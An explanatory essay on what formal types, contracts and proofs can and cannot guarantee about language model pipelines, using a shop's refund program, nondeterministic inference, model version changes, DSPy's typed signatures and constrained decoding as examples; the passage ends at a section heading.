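# Formal specifications of language model pipelines: when they guarantee behaviour and when they only describe interfaces

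## What does it mean to specify a language model pipeline formally?

A language model pipeline is a program that combines one or more requests to a large language model with ordinary code and with tools such as databases or payment systems. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules, of what a program or one of its components must do. Engineers have mostly kept such specifications for systems whose failure has serious consequences. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives chip design and nuclear reactor control as examples. Researchers and developers now write them for pipelines as well, using types, contracts, calculi and theorems. Some guarantee something about what the pipeline will do, while others only describe the kind of text that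 goes in and comes out. The two kinds can look much alike when written down.

### Model calls and pipelines

One request to a language model is a model call. The caller sends a text, the prompt, and receives a text in return. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, writes this as a function:

```
f : Σ* → Distr(Σ*)
```

Here Σ is a finite set of tokens (words, punctuation marks and other symbols), Σ* is the set of all finite strings of tokens, and Distr(Σ*) is the set of probability distributions over those strings. The function f maps each prompt to a distribution over answers, and each call returns one string drawn at random from that distribution. Two calls with the same prompt can return different answers, and both can be wrong.

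A language model pipeline generates a string one token at a time. At each step, the network scores every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. This repeats on the longer text until the software picks a special end token. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) accordingly writes the probability of a whole string as the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, with the probability of the end marker as the last factor.

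Temperature is a setting T that acts on the scores. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which z_t is the score of token t and the sum runs over all tokens u:

```
p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)
```

Suppose the model can choose between two tokens, "refund" with score 2 and "reject" with score 1. At temperature T = 1, the software picks "refund" 73 percent of the time, and at T = 0.3 about 97 percent of the time. As T approaches zero, this approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how widely the software samples from the distribution, not what the model has learned. If "reject" is the right answer, lowering the temperature therefore makes the error more frequent. Some providers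 have also begun to withdraw the setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that code that sets a temperature can get an error from Claude Haiku 5.5, an October 2026 model.

A pipeline surrounds such calls with code that fills in the prompt, reads the answer and acts on it, often without anyone checking. In *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that leaves a closing parenthesis out of a request to another program. A human reader would hardly notice the error, but it may make the other program stop. They argue that better prompts and worked examples make such errors rarer but don't rule them out.

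Since the calls are random, the pipeline's result is random too. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) treats sampling, parsing and executing model-written code as a single probabilistic program with a distribution over results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for AI agents, describes each run by the list of responses it consumed and their joint probability. If the rest of the program is deterministic, the input and the responses determine the outcome, so a proof that covers every possible list of responses covers everything the language model could do, however unlikely.

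### A refund program in notation

The running example is a shop's program that reads a customer's email. A model call returns an action (refund or reject) and an amount, and ordinary code caps the payment at 200 dollars.

```
model  : Text → Distr(Text)
parse  : Text → Decision ∪ {malformed}
pay    : Decision ∪ {malformed} → Amount
handle : Text → Distr(Amount)

Decision = {refund, reject} × Amount
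Amount   = {0, 1, 2, 3, ...}      (whole dollars)

pay(refund, a) = min(a, 200)
pay(reject, a) = 0
pay(malformed) = 0
```

The function `handle` is the whole program. It puts the email into a prompt, calls the model, parses the answer and passes the result to `pay`. The symbols mean that the program must meet the following conditions.

- The arrow in handle commits it to produce some result for every text, including an empty email or an abusive one.
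- Distr allows the result to differ between runs on the same email. With Amount alone on the right, the same email would have to lead to the same payment each time.
- The sign × makes a pair. Every decision carries both an action and an amount, even a rejection, where pay ignores the amount.
- The part "∪ {malformed}" obliges the later code to cope with answers that are not decisions at all. Without it, the program would rest on an unchecked assumption about the language model.
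- Amount excludes −50, and it excludes the word "fifty".

None of these commitments requires the payment to depend on the email's content. A program that paid 200 dollars to everyone who wrote in would have the same signature for `handle`.

Text, Decision and Amount are types, which are classes of values with rules for where a program may use them. A signature is a name together with the types of its input and output. A contract can specify more than a signature, because it pairs what a component may assume about its inputs with what it then guarantees about its outputs. For example, the contract for pay could be that if the input is a decision or the marker malformed, the result is at most 200. Contracts may be loose. Stoica and colleagues mention output conditions that require only a > b, which rule out many wrong results without specifying the exact relation between a and b.

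The semantics of a language is the set of rules that gives its expressions meaning, often by fixing what happens when they run. A single component, such as the function min, has a fixed semantics when the correct outputs for each input are settled and its behaviour does not change unannounced. A theorem is a statement with a proof from stated premises. A type system or proof method is sound if everything it accepts is true under the semantics. Harper's *Practical Foundations for Programming Languages* divides each language feature into its statics, the rules for using it in a program, and its dynamics, the rules for executing it, and treats safety as the coherence of the two. For the shop, this means that if a sound type checker accepts the definition of pay, running pay never yields −50.

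A system that behaves randomly can still be specified formally. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue with random arrivals. Once the mean arrival rate λ and the mean service rate μ are known, the specification is unambiguous, and the server is busy a fraction λ/μ of the time. One could specify a model call just as exactly, as a probability distribution over answers, but it is difficult to state which answers are correct.

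### Four kinds of statement about the program

Suppose the shop's owner requires the model to always return an action and a whole number of dollars. This requirement is an interface description, a specification that covers only the form of inputs and outputs, not whether the outputs are right. Software can enforce it, for instance by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a grammar or schema. Providers offer this as a feature, and Anthropic documents settings that "guarantee schema-conformant tool inputs". An output has schema validity if it has the required fields and data types. Its value accuracy is the share of fields whose contents are correct. If a customer is due 20 dollars for a broken lamp and the model returns (refund, 180), the output is schema-valid, but only one of its two fields is correct, so its value accuracy is one half.

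The claim that no payment exceeds 200 dollars is about behaviour, and its proof is short. Whatever string the model returns, parse turns it into a refund with some amount a, a rejection with some amount, or the marker malformed. For a refund, pay returns min(a, 200), which is at most 200. In the other cases it returns 0. The proof uses no fact about the language model, so the cap is a model-independent guarantee that holds even if the model is broken or manipulated by whoever wrote the email. Stoica and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for one of the failures they list, in which a Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for one dollar. They propose setting a minimum price and checking each offer against it.

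The guarantee also covers only one payment, so a customer who sends ten emails may collect 2,000 dollars. And it holds only if the code sets the 200-dollar cap. If the program read the cap from the model's answer, the email could raise it. This separation is called noninterference, which means that data of one class, here the untrusted email, cannot influence results of another class, here the cap.

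No line of the program enforces the claim that at most 2 percent of refunds are wrong. The owner might have staff review a sample of past refunds and use statistics to turn the number of errors into a bound on the error rate. This gives a conditional guarantee, which holds only if a stated assumption about the model's behaviour is true. Here the assumption is that the model will err on future emails about as often as it did on the sample, which requires similar emails and an unchanged model. In Gross's work, by contrast, a model checker, a program that analyses all the relevant states of a system, computes the probability that a controller meets a requirement, which simulation could only estimate. This is possible because the controller's surroundings have an exact mathematical description, but nobody has such a description of the emails that customers will send next month.

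One can still prove things from the 2 percent figure. If it holds, the expected number of wrong refunds among 1,000 is at most 20, and since the cap limits each refund to 200 dollars, the expected total paid out on wrong refunds is at most 4,000 dollars. The proof is valid, but the shop can rely on this bound only as far as it can rely on the 2 percent figure.

What the owner presumably cares about most is that the program refunds only customers who deserve it. It is easy to write this down in symbols:

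```
deserved : Text → {yes, no}
if handle(e) pays more than 0, then deserved(e) = yes
```

Nobody has settled which emails the function maps to yes, so although the lines look as exact as the cap, there is nothing to prove yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes computing systems as a series of levels, with intention (what clients and users want) at the top and specification just below it. People judge a specification against those intentions. Nobody has yet turned the intention behind "deserved" into a specification.

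The shop could replace it with a rule, for example that the customer bought the item within the last 30 days and has sent it back. This rule has a formal definition, and code with access to the order records could serve as a checker, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects another component's output. But a refund that satisfies the rule may still be undeserved, and formal methods cannot determine how often that happens. In a 1998 passage that Edgar Daylight quotes, the software engineer Michael Jackson made the general point that formalisation can reveal errors in a description of the world but can never show that there are none.

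Even a written policy may not settle whether a refund is due. Stoica and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that a ticket qualified for a refund when under the airline's policy it did not, and the airline eventually had to honour the chatbot's answer. The 2 percent claim has this problem too, because it contains the word "wrong". In practice, a wrong refund is one that a reviewer would have refused, so the figure is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement of who deserves a refund.

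### Notation, mathematical model and running system

Each of these statements can be about the notation, the mathematical model or the running system. The notation is the text of the definitions above. The mathematical model (not to be confused with the language model) is the sets, functions and probability distributions that the text denotes. The running system is the shop's server, the provider's computers and the payment service. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, makes the same distinction for programming languages: a language's strings need a semantics to determine when a program is correct, and the language needs a physical implementation to compute anything.

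Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that any definitive statement about a system, such as that it is safe or deterministic, is really a statement about a mathematical model of it. Lee calls this the Kopetz principle, after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. We can draw conclusions about the system from a proof about the model only where the model is faithful to the system.

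For ordinary code, the inference usually holds. Lee notes that modern chips follow the idealised logic of their designs billions of times a second for years without a fault. For practical purposes, then, min(a, 200) on the shop's server is the min in the proof. The shop still has to check that the server runs this version of the code, that no other route leads to the payment service, that a retry after a network error does not pay twice, and that the payment service treats 200 as dollars.

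When a pipeline calls a language model, both the step from notation to mathematical model and the step from mathematical model to running system can fail in ways that are easy to observe. The temperature setting gives an example of each. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, but most of the company's SDKs still define the field, so code that sets it passes the type checker and then fails when it runs. At temperature zero, the mathematical model allows exactly one answer per prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting produced 80 different answers, because other traffic on a server affects how its arithmetic rounds. After the researchers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers agreed. The running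 system can therefore be made to match the mathematical model in this respect, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

The lines for pay and model look alike, but the line for pay also sets how its component must behave, while the line for model only describes how its component behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Turner's test for telling a specification from a description, which asks whether the text or the thing has to change when they disagree. If the server pays out 250 dollars, the server is at fault and the shop must repair it. If the provider's language model stops matching the shop's distribution, the shop can only revise the distribution or look for another provider.

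Somebody has to decide whether this program may send money to customers. In safety engineering, such a decision is supported by an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Its claims have to be about the running system, while types, contracts and theorems begin as notation. Anyone who uses them in an assurance case therefore needs to know which claims made in the notation also hold for the running system, and what must be true of the model call for them to hold.

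## Does a model call have a fixed meaning that a proof can refer to?

Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, and people disputed what such proofs can establish long before language models existed. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote in 1969 that one can in principle deduce from a program's text every consequence of executing it "in any given environment". Barwise's 1989 paper *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* quoted the sentence without those four words. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to object that compilers and operating systems also affect what a program does. A model call depends on its environment far more, because the text of the shop's refund program contains the call but none of the numbers inside the language model that determine the reply.

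### The dispute over program verification

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) doubt that a long formal proof can give anyone confidence in a program. They argue that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, restate it and use it. They describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof only after a third group's proof supported the American result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that nobody will take such trouble over the proof of a billing program, because the proof is long, shallow and dull.

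They also object that a program is formal but its requirement is informal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof can cover. For working software this step is large, because the specifications are long and change all the time. Their extreme case is the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

The social argument has held up less well than the one about the informal step. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program. Software for building and checking proofs has since improved a great deal, and Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) argue in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that formal verification is compatible with the social side of proof. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that De Millo and colleagues' paper was due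 to appear in a collection of classics even though a colleague of the editor accused it of polemical overreach. But no proof checker removes the informal step, which is the same step the shop's owner has to take from "customers who deserve a refund" to a rule about receipts and dates.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that every program works with a simplified model of its surroundings. Correctness proofs relate the program to that model, but no theory covers how the model relates to the surroundings. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not thought of. Similarly, some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, and cyclists get stuck at them because a bicycle contains too little. A proof that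 the controller responds to every vehicle could be valid in the designers' model even though the real controller does not respond to these cyclists.

Smith also says that designers are tempted to prove that a system raises the voltage on a certain line, because that is much easier to specify than that it launches a missile only if an attack is real. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom Daylight quotes, later made the general point that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

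Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, makes the most sweeping claim, that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

1. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so deduction can establish its properties with certainty.
2. A program that runs on a computer is part of a physical system and causes things to happen there.
3. People learn how physical systems behave from experience, which does not give certainty.
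4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Angry letters followed, along with some careful replies, several of which Barwise summarises. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) answered that the gap between the abstract and the physical becomes very small if one analyses a computer down to its logic gates. They accepted that a physical gate does not always behave like its Boolean function, but argued that anyone who rejects verification for that reason would have to reject physics too. Dobson and Randell thought that the verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program is correct for an explanation of why it is correct.

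In a short mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that program verification is impossible in principle. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step. The example also shows that a proof can establish very little, and Ladkin adds that one must check the specification too. A signature that accepts any text and returns any text is very close to a specification that every program satisfies.

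Barwise thinks both sides tend to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. The Kopetz principle's condition that a model must be faithful applies to all applied mathematics. Models of computers meet it unusually well, because people built computers and know how they work. Barwise is much less hopeful about models of users and surroundings, where many failures start.

By 1990 the positions had moved close together. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a post to an online newsgroup, Fetzer held that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been an opponent until then, said he could disagree with "effectively none of it".

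In the same thread, Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois brought up a radiation machine that had killed patients, supposedly by emitting too much power. He would have made the one routine that turns on the power check it against a limit, so that he knew the program could never set the power to a fatal level. The shop's cap of 200 dollars works in the same way. But Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits about the machine, answered that it had released the correct radiation without the filter that should have weakened it. If so, the power setting would have passed Johnson's check, and a valid proof about the check would not have ruled out the deaths.

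### What a model call adds

All these disputes concern components with a specification they can fail to meet. An AND gate should output 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1, and a gate that does anything else is broken. The correct output of the function min in the shop's code is also defined. Fetzer could point out that no proof rules out a broken gate, but nobody disagreed about what a broken gate is.

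A model call often has no standard for judging whether its answer is correct. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the sampling procedure determine its distribution over answers, which is how likely it is to give each one. If the model refuses a refund for a broken lamp, the distribution can show at most that the refusal was improbable, not that it was wrong.

Engineers have previously used components they could not specify. De Millo and colleagues mention numerical algorithms that were used to build real aeroplanes even though nobody could state the conditions under which they worked. One of them, Reverse Cuthill-McKee, beat an older method in tests for years before anyone proved it was better, but its users agreed on what counted as a better result.

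A proof might treat the model call's correctness as an assumption. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that proofs about secure systems typically assume that the encryption is unbreakable, and that somebody has to justify each such assumption, though not necessarily formally. Cryptographers can define what breaking a cipher would mean and then try to break it. The shop's owner would likewise have to say which answers are correct before assuming that the model gives them.

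### Identical requests at temperature zero

The Thinking Machines Lab experiment that produced 80 different answers at temperature zero used a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers diverged again later, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

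The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000     (1004 rounds to 1000)
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010     (1008 rounds to 1010)
```

Thinking Machines Lab found that a graphics processor does not add its cores' results in an unpredictable order when a model generates text. A common explanation for varying outputs is that it does, because the cores work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

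The order of the additions changes because a server handles requests in batches with other people's requests. When a batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The batch size therefore affects the rounding, which slightly changes the scores. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are almost tied, and every later token depends on that choice.

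The repair is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, the software might always split a sum of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of splitting it into as many equal pieces as there are free cores. In a speed test with 1,000 short requests, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repaired version took 55 and an improved one took 42. LMSYS has since built the method into its serving software. The repair makes answers repeatable on one combination of hardware and software, but a different processor or library version may still round differently.

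Fetzer had argued that a running program can depart from its abstract counterpart. This is a case of it, although no part is broken. Given the complete set of requests, the server does the same thing every time. A single customer of the server cannot see the other requests, so for that customer the answer is a function of two things, only one of which appears in the notation:

```
in the notation:   answer = g(prompt)
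on the server:     answer = g(prompt, batch)
```

If "refund" and "reject" are nearly tied for some email, the shop may pay at noon and refuse at midnight.

### Models that change under the same name

A provider can also replace the model itself. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 percent of the time, and the June version 51 percent. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions over the same months. So a newer version can be worse at a particular task, even though the pipeline's types and signatures stay the same.

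Ordinary software changes too, and De Millo and colleagues complained that a proof may not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. But a programmer who edits a line knows what changed and can redo the proof, while the customer of a hosted model can't inspect the provider's changes. Using a dated version that the provider leaves unchanged avoids this problem until the provider retires it.

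Even with fixed weights, the distribution depends slightly on the software that runs the model. Thinking Machines Lab give an example from reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the weights. The two programs computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. Without a correction, the model's performance collapsed partway through training. When the researchers made the two programs agree exactly, training went smoothly.

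Stoica and colleagues suggest measuring a system's performance when it goes into service, using that measurement as the specification, and watching for a decline. This is probably the most practical defence for the shop, but customers may start to write different emails, and the resulting decline can look just like one caused by a new model. The specification also requires only that the system do as well as before, so a model that wrongly refused one customer in ten at the start would still meet it if it continued to do so.

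### The prompt as a specification

If a model call has a specification, the natural place to look for it is the prompt, which contains the model's instructions. Stoica and colleagues split a specification into two parts. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to check a result. The equation x³ − x = 0 serves as both, because it defines the problem and anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but a person who has to ask it has no way to check the answer.

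The prompt "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is ambiguous. It could mean a flight from Italy to France or a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. The person asking can remove the ambiguity by adding a few words. Stoica and colleagues think this is true of many ambiguous prompts, but not all. Nobody knows how to make "Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style" unambiguous, and the person asking for the poem may not know what a good one would look like.

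Their proposals for clearer statements mostly copy what people do when they give each other instructions:

- The system can generate several answers and show the user where they differ. If some versions of a word-counting program treat "The" and "the" as the same word and others don't, the user learns that the request left this open.
- The model can state the assumptions behind its answer, such as "flying" and "Italy".
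- The prompt can draw on the rules of a profession or an organisation, which already give some words an exact meaning.
- The user can write the prompt as if for a stranger who shares none of the background.

They suggest checking results by having the model supply a proof with its code, or by running the code in an isolated copy of the system before anything irreversible happens. A model could also write the test for its own answer. For example, if asked for the tallest building west of the Mississippi, it might add a requirement to check that the building is in the United States and that its coordinates lie west of the river.

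Comparing several answers seems the most useful of these for the shop. Suppose a customer returns a lamp after 31 days because the delivery took a week. If half of the sampled answers are refunds, the owner has found a case that the policy doesn't settle. But the method can also flag clear questions and miss ambiguous ones. Stoica and colleagues note that a clear question can have several correct answers, such as two equally fast routes. A model might also resolve an ambiguity the same way every time, for instance by always assuming that "Venice" means the city in Italy, and then the answers agree and the owner doesn't see the ambiguity. None of the proposals can decide what the shop owes its customers; they can only show the owner that someone has to decide.

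### Rules written into the prompt

Developers sometimes put formal notation in the prompt to avoid ambiguity. The shop could paste in the definition of pay and tell the model to follow it. An interpreter, the program that executes code, would follow this definition because it has no other source for what pay means. But a language model was also trained on a great deal of other text in which similar symbols meant something else, so it may not follow the definition.

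Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models follow the rules they are given or what they learned in training. They wrote out the complete rules of a small version of the programming language C, then gave 11 models these rules and a program and asked for the final values of its variables. One variant of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that x + y subtracts and x − y adds. Another replaced the usual symbols with characters from the little-known Caucasian Albanian script. Conventional software computed the correct values.

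The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation. Given a rule and five English descriptions, or a description and five rules, most models chose the correct match nearly every time. The table gives the percentage of correct final results on 162 short, human-written programs. The rules were written in small-step semantics, a notation in which each rule describes one elementary step.

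| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason first | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek's DS-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

In the last two columns, the model has to use the rules in the prompt, and the rules have the same structure in both. QwQ succeeded on 86 percent of the programs when the symbols were unfamiliar, but on 7 percent when the symbols were familiar and had new meanings. The first result shows that it could apply the rules, so in the second case it most likely fell back on the symbols' usual meanings.

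Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost perfectly here, but on harder, machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69 percent with the usual meanings and 39 percent with exchanged ones. When asked to list every rule and intermediate state for the short programs, only four models got any program completely right, and the best score was 35 percent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well do better. A better score would still only measure how often a model follows the rules, while the interpreter follows them by construction.

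The shop's risk is greatest where a definition conflicts with ordinary usage. If the prompt defines "refund" as store credit only, the model may still promise a customer money, so the definition has to be in the code that issues refunds.

The same study also shows how much the form of a prompt can matter. With the rules in a second notation, K semantics, GPT-4o-mini was right 26 percent of the time when it answered directly and 78 percent when the prompt told it to reason first. Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly, scored 29 percent with the correct rules and 50 percent with none. QwQ scored 71 percent on exchanged meanings in K semantics but 7 percent in small-step semantics, although both sets of rules defined the same language. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as spacing and separators,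 and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model differed by up to 76 percentage points.

Unlike two descriptions with the same meaning in a formal semantics, a prompt and its paraphrase are not interchangeable, because the function f from prompts to distributions takes a string of tokens as its input. What the shop has established about one may not hold for the other.

### What a probability distribution can represent

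Sampling is the easy case. If the model answers "refund" 73 percent of the time for some email, the distribution f(x) for the prompt x records exactly that. Batch effects fit as well. If b stands for the state of the server and f_b for the distribution in that state, then

```
f(x) = Σ_b P(b) · f_b(x)
```

Suppose that at temperature zero, the model answers "refund" to an email whose top two answers are nearly tied only when the server is busy, which is 30 percent of the time. Then f(x) gives "refund" a probability of 0.3. This is correct for a single request, but two requests sent a moment apart probably reach the server in a similar state, so the shop should not treat the second as an independent check on the first. Different wordings also cause no difficulty in principle, because each prompt has its own distribution, but knowing the distribution for one prompt helps little in predicting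 the distribution for another.

If the provider replaces the model without announcing it, the shop's model changes from f₁ to f₂, and no amount of data about f₁ determines f₂. The owner could estimate how often providers replace their models, but would also need to know how the new model will treat broken lamps. Any error bound computed from the old answers is a bound for f₁, which the shop no longer uses. A proof that covers every possible answer, like those the LLMbda calculus allows, still holds after the change because it does not depend on f.

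Undefined correctness is not a gap in the owner's knowledge of f at all. Let C(x) be the set of correct answers to the prompt x. The error rate is

```
error(x) = P(y is not in C(x)),   where y is drawn from f(x)
```

For the email that gets a refund 73 percent of the time and a rejection otherwise, the error rate is 27 percent if the customer deserves a refund and 73 percent if not. If nobody has decided whether the customer deserves one, the error rate is undefined, even for someone who knows f exactly. The owner could ask ten reviewers and, if eight would grant the refund, record a probability of 0.8. That number is well defined, and one can prove things about it, but it measures how much the reviewers agree.

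## What does a typed prompting framework enforce?

A typed prompting framework is a library that lets a developer declare the input and output types of a model call. The library writes the prompt, calls the model and converts the reply into values of the declared types. Only some of these steps can stop a wrong value from being returned, even though the result looks like an ordinary typed function. DSPy, an open-source Python library, is a convenient example because its documentation includes the source code for most of these steps.

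### From a declared type to a returned value

In DSPy, the shop could declare its model call like this:

```
class HandleEmail(dspy.Signature):
    """Decide whether the customer is due a refund, and how much."""
    email:  str = dspy.InputField()
    action: Literal["refund", "reject"] = dspy.OutputField()
    amount: int = dspy.OutputField(ge=0, le=200)
```

The docstring, the line in triple quotation marks, states the task in English. `Literal` permits only the listed words, `int` means an integer, and `ge` and `le` set the lowest and highest amounts.

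1. DSPy writes a prompt. According to DSPy's *Signatures in depth*, the docstring becomes the instructions, and the fields follow in the order of their declaration. The prompt also describes the expected layout, gives the type of each field and mentions the limits 0 and 200.
2. The model returns a string.
3. The adapter, the part of DSPy that formats prompts and parses replies, looks for a header for each output field and takes the text below it.
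4. The adapter converts each piece of text to the declared type. It first tries to repair broken JSON, a common notation for structured data, and then has the validation library Pydantic check the result.
5. If a field is missing or a conversion fails, the adapter raises an error. By default, DSPy then calls the model again with a prompt that asks for JSON, and the program sees an error only if the second attempt fails too.

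The prompt in step 1 is only a request for the types. Steps 4 and 5 enforce them, so if the call returns normally, the action is one of the two words and the amount is an integer, whatever string the model produced. This guarantee holds for any model, but it covers only the form of the output.

DSPy treats the limits on the amount less strictly. In its published code, the parser checks each value against the field's type, here `int`, while the limits are stored in a separate record used to build the prompt. Judging by this code, amounts of 900 and −50 would both pass. The shop's `pay` function reduces 900 to 200, but it returns −50 unchanged because min(−50, 200) is −50. The proof that `pay` never returns −50 relied on the type Amount in the shop's notation, which excluded negative numbers. A developer can make Pydantic check the limits too by defining a Pydantic class that contains them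 and using it as the field's type.

Other parts of a signature have no check at all. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi et al., 2023) explains that the library infers meaning from field names, so `english_document -> french_translation` produces a prompt for a translation. Both fields default to strings, so a reply in German would pass. The paper acknowledges that signatures "simply define an interface" and give hints about the expected behaviour.

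### Tuning the prompt against a metric

DSPy can also improve its prompts automatically. An optimiser takes a program, some training examples and a metric, a function that scores the program's results. One optimiser runs the program on the examples, keeps the runs that pass the metric and adds them to the prompt as worked examples. Others, such as GEPA, rewrite the docstring but leave the field names alone, since the surrounding code refers to them.

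Khattab and colleagues tuned simple GPT-3.5 programs and raised their scores from 33 to 82 percent on mathematical word problems and from 32 to 46 percent on questions that need several searches. But these scores are averages over test questions. Nothing in the tuned program detects the 18 percent of mathematical answers that are still wrong, and the parser accepts them if they have the right form.

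For the shop, a natural metric is agreement with the staff's decisions on, say, 100 past emails. If the metric compares only the action, the optimiser does not select for prompts that get the amount right. Even with a good metric, the winning prompt's score is probably too high, because the optimiser chose it from many candidates for doing well on those same 100 emails. The owner needs fresh emails to measure the error rate, and has to measure it again after every optimisation because a new prompt changes the distribution over answers.

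### Assertions and what replaced them

Some conditions are easy to check in code but awkward to express as a type. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) introduced two constructs for such conditions, and in its four case studies, outputs complied with them more often. In an example from DSPy's documentation, a program has to write search queries of at most 100 characters. When the model's first query is too long, DSPy calls the model again with the failed query and the message "Query should be short and less than 100 characters", and the second query is short enough.

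When the retries run out, `Assert` stops the program with an error, while `Suggest` logs the failure and continues. If the shop had used `Assert` to check that the amount was between 0 and 200, the code after the check would run only if it was, whatever the model did. With `Suggest`, that code would run either way, so the check would not guarantee that the amount was in range.

DSPy no longer supports either construct. DSPy's *Output Refinement* lists `BestOfN` and `Refine` as the replacements from version 2.6 on. The library reached version 3.2.1 in May 2026 (DSPy, 2026). Both replacements run a module up to N times, score each result with a function that the developer supplies, and stop early if a result reaches a threshold. `Refine` also prompts a model for advice between attempts. According to DSPy's *Built-in module variants*, that prompt includes the source code of both the module and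 the scoring function.

If no attempt reaches the threshold, they return the highest-scoring one. Like `Suggest`, they let the program continue, so a developer who replaces an `Assert` with `Refine` loses the hard stop. The shop can restore it with an ordinary if-statement that checks the amount before paying.

### Constrained decoding

DSPy's parser checks a reply once it is complete. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the software is choosing tokens, so it never produces an invalid reply. *Imprompt* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) outlines the usual loop. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and a program called a matcher tracks how far the text has progressed through the grammar.

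1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The matcher uses its current state to mark each token as allowed or blocked. A token is allowed if the text can still become a valid string after it. These marks form the mask.
3. The software sets the probabilities of the blocked tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalisation.
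4. The software draws one of the allowed tokens and appends it to the text, and the matcher updates its state. The loop then starts again, until the text is a complete valid string.

If p(t | s) is the model's probability for token t after the text s, and m(t, s) is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for blocked ones, the new probability is

```
q(t | s) = p(t | s) · m(t, s) / Σ_u p(u | s) · m(u, s)
```

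For the shop, once the text reaches the start of the action, the mask leaves only tokens that begin or continue "refund" or "reject". Every reply the loop finishes is valid, whatever probabilities the model assigns. But the mask affects those probabilities, so it can change which valid answer the shop gets.

### How masking can turn a rejection into a refund

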